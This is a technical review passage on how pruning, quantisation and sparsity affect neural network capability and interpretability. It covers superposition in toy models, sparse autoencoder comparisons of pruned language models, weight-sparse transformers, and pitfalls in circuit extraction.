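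Retrying works for loops because they are easy to see. A correct answer that the model now ranks lower is harder to recover, because nothing marks the right sample among ten unless the task allows a check, such as running a program. Software can also prevent some format failures. For two of its short tasks, Hostinger used software that blocks any token that would break the required format, and at least 99.9% of those answers were valid. The same software could prevent invalid data in an email, but not a layout that overflows a phone screen.

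Changing the model's internal activity can also help it finish. Nguyen and colleagues computed the average difference in internal activity between continuations that finished and continuations that looped from the same starting point, then added that difference at every token. In the 14B model at 60% sparsity, this raised the share of finished MATH-500 attempts from 80.2% to 88.9%. Accuracy rose less, from 67.6% to 72.5%, compared with 88.4% for the parent model.

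Recovering lost ability generally takes further training. On programming problems, the same pruned model rose from 37.6% to 42.9% with the change in activity and to 51.8% after training on its parent's solutions, still far below the parent's 73.2%. The type of training also matters, since the final reinforcement learning stage for NVIDIA's compact Nemotron model had little effect. Choosing experts better may not help at this stage. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) tested whether a coding model that kept a quarter of its experts failed on problems that especially needed the deleted ones. The unpruned model used those experts almost equally on problems that the pruned model failed and problems that it solved, so the damage was a general loss of capacity.

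### Looped puzzle solvers

Some small networks reason without writing out intermediate steps. They apply one block of weights repeatedly to an internal state and produce the whole answer at the end, so any damage to the block affects every pass. Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, removed a quarter of the structure of such networks, which have only 5 to 7 million weights.

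| Puzzle | Parent, cells right | Parent, puzzles solved | Pruned, cells right | Pruned, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 99.5% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 0% |
| Sudoku | 87.5% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ARC (abstract grid patterns) | 87.6% | 36.0% | 0.3% | 0% |

With 86.4% of cells correct, the pruned network got about 122 of the 900 cells in a maze wrong on average, and one wrong cell is enough to make a solution wrong. The 86.4% probably overstates how well it solves mazes, because most cells are walls or open squares away from the path, and a network can get those right by copying the maze it was given.

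Many networks with rounded weights also collapsed, but Kolawole and colleagues could repair most of them. The typical collapsed network kept 5% of its original accuracy, which rose to 96% after 16 final passes with more precise weights. Rounding shifts the state in which the loop settles, and the precise passes move it back. Weights of 8 bits were precise enough for this, so the repair needs few extra resources. For a pruned network, the more precise copy would be the unpruned parent, and keeping that would cancel the memory saving.

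### Testing a compact model

A useful test has the compact model write complete answers at the length needed in practice, and counts an answer as correct only if all of it works. It should report the token limit and separate unfinished answers from wrong ones, because retrying can fix many answers that loop but few that are wrong. It should also cover languages and tasks that were missing from the calibration data. Any test of a repair by training should let the unrepaired model retry as well, since in Jha's final test retries solved more additional problems than the trained corrections did.

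Tests that feed the model a finished text can miss these failures. Kolawole and colleagues found looped language models whose loss on given text rose only slightly although their own writing had collapsed. In the Hostinger study, two measurements of the compact model's own writing did better and took little compute. They were how often it looped and the perplexity of its answers under the parent model. Across five versions of each model, they ranked quality with average Kendall correlations of 0.74 and 0.70. Neither needs reference answers, so an engineer can use them to discard bad candidates before running the full test.

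## What happens to features when a network has fewer neurons

A layer with fewer neurons has to drop some features or let several features share the same neurons. Sharing makes the layer harder to interpret, because the activity of one neuron no longer has a single meaning. Making a network compact by deleting single connections does not force neurons to share, because it leaves every neuron in place.

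### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, but it allows for features that people don't yet understand.

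In a smaller network, a feature often corresponds to a direction rather than to a neuron. For example, the activity of a two-neuron layer is a point in a plane, and a feature is a direction in that plane. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

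Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but it isn't the only cause. In a two-neuron layer, two features can have directions at right angles, so they don't overlap, but if both directions are diagonal, each neuron responds to both features. A reader can still separate the features by finding their directions. Superposition is a more serious problem because some information about which features are present is lost.

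A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore represent many more than n features if it tolerates a little interference between them. Interference between rare features is infrequent because they seldom occur together.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a very small network:

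y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x lists the strength of each feature. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and Wx is the activity of the narrow layer. Multiplying by Wᵀ expands that activity back to one number per feature. The network then adds the bias b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero to give the output y. The network is trained to make y equal to x.

A network with two neurons and five features represented more of the features when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, it represented the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

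In the pentagon, features A, B, C, D and E have directions of length 1, placed in order around a circle 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.309. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. The table shows the outputs when the active features have strength 1.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
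|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours B and E receive 0.309 from the overlap, which the bias cancels exactly. When A and C are active together, each receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into zero. B is inactive but overlaps with both, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309.

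Someone reading the two neurons would make the same mistake, even with the correct directions for all five features. The layer's activity when A and C are both present is identical to its activity when B alone is present at strength 0.62, so inspecting the layer more closely can't separate the two cases. The reader can only say that B is more likely, because A and C rarely occur together. This is one way a compact network might hide behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it.

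Despite such errors, sharing neurons gives a lower average error than dedicating them to single features if the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, always at strength 1. The pentagon's squared error, summed over the five features, averages 0.12. A layer that gives A and B a neuron each and always outputs 0.1 for the other three has an average error of 0.27. If each feature is active on half of the inputs, the pentagon's average error rises to 1.47, while two dedicated neurons and a constant output of 0.5 for the other three features give 0.75.

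### Which features share

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), the share of a dimension that a layer gives to feature i is called its capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons.

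Scherlis and colleagues then worked out the best allocation for a small network that has to add up the squares of many features, each multiplied by its importance v. Their answer is

C = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] × v/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The threshold λ is set so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The kurtosis k measures how strongly a feature's values concentrate in rare, large bursts. If a feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a fixed positive or negative value equally often, k is 1 divided by the share of inputs on which it is active.

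Features with importance above λ each get a whole dimension, those between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions, and those below that range get none. When features are active on one input in 11 (k = 11), those with importance between λ/5 and λ share. When features are active on one input in 101 (k = 101), the range starts at λ/50, so many more of them share. If k is 3 or less, which here means that features are active on at least a third of inputs, none of them share.

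Removing a neuron raises λ. The table applies the formula to four features, each active on one input in 11.

| Importance | Capacity with two neurons | Capacity with one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With two neurons, the most important feature has its own dimension, so a reader could interpret it cleanly. With one neuron, even that feature shares a dimension, and the two features of middling importance are barely represented. The formula assumes independent, equally frequent features, which real networks don't have. Still, Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes (own dimension, shared dimension and no representation) in a network with a different task.

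### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Nobody knows a real network's true features in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction is one feature.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the autoencoder's output to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents. They compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs, and then

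F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

ψ = F / N

The number of effective features per neuron is ψ = F/N, where F is the effective number of features and N is the number of neurons. A ψ above 1 means superposition. If four features have equal shares of the activity in a two-neuron layer, F is 4 and ψ is 2. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.56 and ψ is 1.28.

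On small networks like the pentagon, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the value computed directly from the weights. On larger networks, it is better for comparisons than for absolute counts, which change with the autoencoder's size and settings. The paper gives two counts for one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 5,600 and about 10,000.

Narrowing a network doesn't always produce superposition. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and compressed their activity into fewer and fewer dimensions. In the reversal task, which started with 45 dimensions, the number of effective features per dimension (ψ) rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then levelled off. Further compression reduced the number of effective features along with the dimensions, until the networks failed at the task. This is probably because these tasks need most of their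 features on every input, so features that shared dimensions would constantly interfere with each other. A compact network for such a task may therefore stop working before superposition makes it unreadable.

Bereska and colleagues also tested a proposed link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that attackers might exploit interference, much as someone could always make the pentagon give a wrong answer by choosing an input that contains both A and C. If superposition were the main cause of this weakness, training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition.

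Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in two-class image classifiers to as much as twice the original, but lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class classifiers. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Robustness therefore doesn't require less superposition, although adversarial training did reduce superposition, as originally predicted, in narrow networks on harder tasks, which are the closest to compact networks.

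### The same weights on more neurons

If crowding is the problem, a network should improve when the same number of weights is spread over more neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026), Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a logical formula like those that Bebchuk and Shavit used to study lottery tickets. The formula had eight clauses of four variables each, and the network had eight hidden neurons. After some training, they replaced each neuron with two, gave each new neuron half of the old one's inputs, deleted a few small weights to keep the total constant, and continued training.

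The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. The wider network reached 99.4% when the variables of a clause stayed together on one neuron, and 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random. Random division helps because two clauses can interfere fully in a neuron only if all eight of their variables reach it. Kong and colleagues estimate that halving each neuron's inputs makes full interference about 128 times rarer across the layer, even with twice as many neurons.

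The same procedure improved small image classifiers, especially the narrowest ones. On images, grouping related inputs was no better than dividing them at random, probably because the grouping method didn't find the true features. A control network with the same number of neurons and weights, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse, so adding neurons was not enough on its own. All these networks are small, and Kong and colleagues haven't tried the method on transformers. Gao and colleagues take the combination of many neurons and few connections much further in their weight-sparse transformers.

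The number of non-zero weights is a poor guide to how crowded a layer's features are. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. Deleting 90% of them leaves 100,000 weights and all 1,000 dimensions. A dense layer with 100,000 weights connects about 316 neurons to 316 others, so the same features would have to share less than a third as many dimensions. Of Xu and colleagues' three Llama models, which were made sparse or small to the same degree, only the narrowed one loses dimensions in this way.

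### Interference weights

Crowding also affects the connections between features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic studied this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but all information passes through a vector of 256 numbers, so the tokens' directions must overlap.

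Researchers read the model by computing its virtual weights, which are the direct effects of each token, position or feature on each feature or output. A virtual weight is a product of the matrices that connect two units, so it can be large even if connecting those units was never useful during training. For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely, and that token never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It is an interference weight, a side effect of fitting many directions into 256 dimensions.

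Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight by its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing each one would raise or lower the loss. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh its effect. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place. For a feature that detects Chinese text, though, the largest weights were also the useful ones.

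Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The remaining 30% are still too many to read easily. They come to about 99 million, because there are 331 million virtual weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of actual ones. Nearly half of the sampled weights helped on average, so a better score for choosing what to remove probably wouldn't make the model much sparser. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of features might. Removing virtual weights also can't shrink the original network, because no single stored weight corresponds to a virtual one.

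### Features in pruned image classifiers

An early test of pruning and readability gave a reassuring result. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau pruned the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 by the lottery ticket procedure, rewinding to weights from early in training. They scored readability with network dissection, which works as follows:

1. Show the network images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects.
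2. For each channel, mark the places where its activity is in its highest 0.5%.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is marked or labelled.
4. Count the channel as interpretable if this ratio exceeds 0.05 for some concept.

The study covered 2,048 channels near the end of the network. In three separately trained networks, the number of interpretable channels and the number of concepts stayed about the same until 83.2% of the weights had been pruned. Beyond that, both declined gradually, as did accuracy. Pruning didn't make the networks easier to interpret. The paper's abstract says the decline begins after more than 90% of the weights are pruned, a less cautious figure than the one in its detailed results.

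At 89% sparsity, the pruned network had almost as many interpretable channels as its parent, but many individual channels had changed. Nearly 80% of the parent's interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so only about 55% of the original labels were still correct. Someone who had labelled the parent's channels would have had to check each label again.

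Network dissection is also a lenient test, because a channel can pass with an overlap of only 5% while responding to several other things. Frankle and Bau deleted only connections, so the pruned network had as many channels as its parent. They point out that removing whole channels might have a different effect. It could force more concepts into each remaining channel, or it could remove only channels that were never needed, leaving a larger share of interpretable ones.

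### Features in pruned language models

Four recent studies used sparse autoencoders to compare language models before and after pruning. They test whether an explanation of the original model still applies to the pruned one. But they too removed individual weights and kept every neuron, so they don't show how removing neurons affects a language model's features.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with the pruning method Wanda. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models worked almost as well on the pruned models as autoencoders trained on the pruned models themselves.

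The pruning method matters a good deal, however. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) compared three methods on four models, again at 50% sparsity and with the original autoencoders. The table gives average scores for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, and higher scores are better. The first row measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's real activity. The other rows test two interventions. One deletes the features behind an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession. The other deletes the features of one concept and checks that other concepts are unaffected.

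| Test | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Removing an association | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Isolating a concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the reconstruction score by under 3% but the intervention scores by 57% and 79%. An engineer who checked only the reconstruction would think the parent's features still worked. Gupte and colleagues prove that the added reconstruction error is limited by how much pruning changes the layer's outputs on real inputs. Wanda and SparseGPT take those inputs into account, unlike magnitude pruning. In Mistral-7B, however, magnitude pruning left the ability to remove associations intact.

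Even light pruning can degrade individual features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through Gemma-2-2B before and after magnitude pruning removed about 16% of its weights, and correlated each feature's activity in the two runs. Perplexity rose by about 6%, but only 38.6% of the active features had a correlation above 0.9. Another 61.2% were between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.2% were lower, so most features were degraded rather than destroyed. The share of features counted as surviving depends on the chosen threshold. In a similar test on a smaller model, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raised that share from 62% to 80%.

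Damage to one part of a model may not show in its outputs, because other parts can compensate. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that transformers compensated for damaged attention heads, which move information between tokens, although larger models compensated less.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate autoencoders on the original and pruned models and looked for features with similar directions in both. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth.

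This method is sensitive to the autoencoders' random starts. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different starts matched on fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons between models used one random seed as the reference, and autoencoders that start from the same random directions may end with similar ones simply because of that shared start. This would inflate the match most for rare features, since training adjusts them least often. But Duan, who used a single fixed autoencoder, also found that frequently active features were more vulnerable, so the pattern is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

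Borobia and colleagues also report that the features that survive pruning are no more important to the model than those that don't, but their test provides little evidence about importance. Deleting a well-matched feature from the original Gemma 3 changed its predictions by a KL divergence of 0.695, and deleting a poorly matched one changed them by 0.696. These figures are suspiciously similar, and suspiciously large for single features out of more than 9,000. Each test replaced the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which probably caused most of the change.

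The results also show that an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activity well even when the model has almost completely lost the ability to predict text. After the Wanda pruning method removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000. The official autoencoder for the original model still missed only 2.4% of the variation in the layer's activity, compared with 1.1% before pruning.

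## Do sparse connections make a network readable?

Removing most of the connections from Frankle and Bau's image classifiers did not make them easier to interpret, but the classifiers had learned their task before the pruning started. Limiting connections while a network is still learning or evolving can change which solution it finds. Researchers have tested whether that solution is easier to read, first in tiny evolved networks and later in language models with almost all their weights at zero.

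### Evolution with a cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) asked whether penalising connections makes evolving networks modular. A modular network consists of clusters of neurons, with many connections within clusters and few between them. It should be easier to read because a person can study one cluster at a time.

Their main task used an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to determine whether both sides contained one. The task divides naturally into checking the left side, checking the right side and combining the two answers. The networks had at most 14 hidden neurons, and Clune and colleagues scored them on all 256 possible patterns, so the experiment didn't test generalisation.

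The study compared networks evolved for performance alone with networks evolved for both performance and low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Selection took connection cost into account only a quarter of the time, so performance still mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population.

Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a standard score:

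Q = (share of connections inside modules) − (share expected by chance)

An algorithm first searches for the division into modules that gives the largest Q. Suppose a network has 20 connections and divides into two equal clusters, with 18 connections inside the clusters. About half would fall inside by chance, so Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
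|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One neuron solves the left side, another the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

In the last two rows, the starting networks had already solved the first task perfectly. The new task combines the same parts differently, so a modular network needs to change only the last step.

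Penalising connections improved performance as well as modularity, although it added a constraint. Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every combination of penalty and modularity, and found perfect ones at almost all of them. Selection for performance alone therefore does not favour modular networks. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were modular, so selection that also penalises connections does favour them. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length had a similar effect. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not, so the effect depends on selection.

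A high modularity score (Q) doesn't guarantee that the modules mean anything. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that needs information from all eight pixels and has no separate parts, and the connection cost still raised Q, though by less. They write that modular networks are easier to understand, but did not test this on people. In the retina task, fewer than half the runs produced a pair of neurons that a reader could label "object on the left" and "object on the right".

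### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also give the right output for every input and still be disorganised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

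The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15 and received mutated copies. Picbreeder used a version of NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small networks and adds parts. Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rewrote it as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train the same layered architecture from random weights until it drew practically the same skull.

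In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end, and some neurons correspond to the skull's eyes, nose or mouth. The gradient-trained network has no symmetrical neurons until its output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull wink or open its mouth, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to anything. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a "unified factored representation" and the trained network's a "fractured entangled representation".

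Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was equally orderly along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised. The pictures in the paper were chosen to show both networks at their best, but the researchers released all the others.

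This comparison can't isolate the effect of size or sparsity, because the evolved network was sparse and the trained one dense, but they also differed in training method and history. Visitors selected pictures that interested them, and nobody selected for compactness. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later generations built on that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human choices. Those networks needed more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that people's free choice of intermediate pictures mattered more than the algorithm.

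Sparse wiring alone did not produce the orderly solution. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original sparse architecture of the skull network from random weights, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts, and the network never drew the skull properly. They also argue that the shortest description of a picture need not be the most useful one. The most compressed skull network might have no single weight that opens the mouth, because drawing a fixed picture doesn't require one.

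Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) supplied part of the missing comparison in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They trained dense networks on Picbreeder images and pruned them to the same number of weights in different ways. Their own method removes a neuron if the picture it produces is nearly identical to that of another neuron in the same layer. In one example, it cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clear shapes and left-right symmetry. The other pruning methods they tried didn't have this effect.

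To measure the difference, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Their method scored above zero on all three images, while the lottery ticket procedure, Wanda and a third standard method all scored exactly zero. They conclude that which connections remain matters more than how many. However, a pruned network would also score zero if it could no longer draw the picture even before any weight was changed. The score also measures robustness to small changes, which isn't the same as readability.

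Two papers from November 2026 examine the benefits of orderly internals and how to get them without Picbreeder. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks on one part of a picture or function, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured how much the rest deteriorated. For example, a network for y = |x| might be trained towards a steeper slope on positive numbers only. If one weight sets the slope on both sides, the negative side changes and returns with the positive side. A network that learned the two sides separately has no such link. Orderly networks forgot substantially less, but only if the variations fitted their organisation and the steps were small enough.

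Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, obtained more regular internals by ordinary gradient descent. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's internal activity, and trained the network to do its task while keeping that activity easy to reconstruct. A network trained with the autoencoder to draw a butterfly had visibly more symmetrical neurons than one trained without it. On division modulo 97, a small transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps, not counting those used to train the autoencoder. The method encourages a kind of compactness in the network's patterns of activity, but it doesn't remove any weights.

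### Language models with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues applied the sparsity constraint directly to the weights of transformers trained to predict Python code, leaving as few as one weight in 1,000 non-zero. Most of the models had eight layers, which passed along a vector of 2,048 numbers. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few entries in that vector. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections the model needs elsewhere.

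These models are compact only in their number of non-zero weights. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept that number fixed, it became more capable and easier to interpret. Kong and colleagues had earlier seen a similar improvement in accuracy when they spread the same weights over more neurons. In the sparsest models, each non-zero weight also needs about 11 bits to record its position, on top of the bits for its value.

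To test readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

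A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron or a single number that part of the model reads, writes or uses for attention. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search for a circuit leaves the model's weights alone and learns only a mask:

1. Give every node a mask value between −1 and 1. Keep the node if the value is positive. Otherwise, freeze its activity at its average over the training data.
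2. Run the masked model on examples of the task, and compute the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept.
3. Adjust the mask values to reduce this total, and repeat.
4. Keep just enough nodes to reach a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

An on-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so step 3 uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The results depend heavily on settings such as the penalty size, so Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task.

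A sparse model and a dense model predicted code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's circuits at the same task loss.

### Reading a circuit

Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three may be more readable than most.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines which mark the model writes. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine in the circuit, so a reader might have found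 the circuit just by following connections. Some of the nodes had the same meaning in ordinary code as in the test examples, but others didn't.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It works by averaging:

1. A detector becomes active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activity over all the preceding tokens.
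3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore make the model treat a long nested list as flat, and stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it treat a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues tested both cases on the complete model, with nothing ablated, and it made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists.

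This is strong evidence that the explanation is right, because it predicted errors that nobody had used to find the circuit. The errors also show that a mechanism can be readable and still work badly. Not every circuit was this clear. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left another 59 nodes out of their description, and these add 1,217 more connections. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

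### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because processors can't easily skip scattered zeros. Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model.

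They suggest using sparse models to help explain dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with simple translators between the two models' internal activity. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one was correct. A similar experiment on the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect. It is encouraging that the behaviour changed in the expected direction, but this doesn't show that the two models compute it in the same way.

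### When an extracted circuit is wrong

In February 2026 a researcher replicated the work on models trained on simple English stories, and found reasons to distrust the circuits. The basic result mostly held up. On two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked readable, but several didn't describe what the full model was doing.

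The first warning came from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary task, a sentence opening such as "when Leo went home," is followed by "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The full model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was at least easier to find.

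Nodes also changed roles when the rest of the model was removed. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit, with the opposite sign. Another classified sentences as questions in the circuit but not in the full model. In one of the pronoun circuits, an attention head that attends to the name in the full model attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active only on names, so the other words added almost nothing to the average. Inspecting this circuit alone would not reveal that the head attends to the name in the full model.

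The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The examples used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time with different genders and 81% with the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 searches that differed only in their random start, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were wrong almost every time on same-gender sentences.

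### How ablation can create a behaviour

A search for a mask can encode a simple rule in its choice of nodes, even if the model never learned that rule. Specifying which 30 of a model's 10,000 nodes to keep takes about 290 bits, while a rule that gives each of ten names one of two answers takes only 10. The supermasks described earlier, which make random networks useful without training, are an extreme case.

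Deleting nodes also changes the input to the remaining ones. Suppose a neuron gets +3 from one node and −3 from another, so it stays inactive in the full model. If the search deletes the second node, the neuron becomes active and can affect the output in a way it didn't in the full model. A search over thousands of nodes can exploit many such cancellations.

Layer normalisation can make a circuit more confident than the full model, even when the circuit contributes less towards the right answer. Transformers rescale their internal vector to a standard size before using it. Suppose the full model's last vector has length 10, with a component of 1 towards the right answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that component to 0.1. A circuit's vector might have length 1.25 and a component of only 0.5 towards the answer, which rescaling turns into 0.4. The circuit contributes half as much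 as the full model but ends up four times as confident, because deleting everything else has shortened the overall vector.

One possible remedy is to make the circuit use the full model's scaling factors. In the replication, this made the circuits much larger at the same loss. They did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so scaling isn't the whole problem.

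Another proposal is to delete random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them. If those nodes don't matter, the answer should be the same whichever ones are missing. A circuit that relies on a particular set of cancellations should fail this test. A stricter version looks for the most damaging subset, but has to use the same subset for a whole batch of examples. If the subset were chosen separately for each example, chance variation could make even a correct circuit fail.

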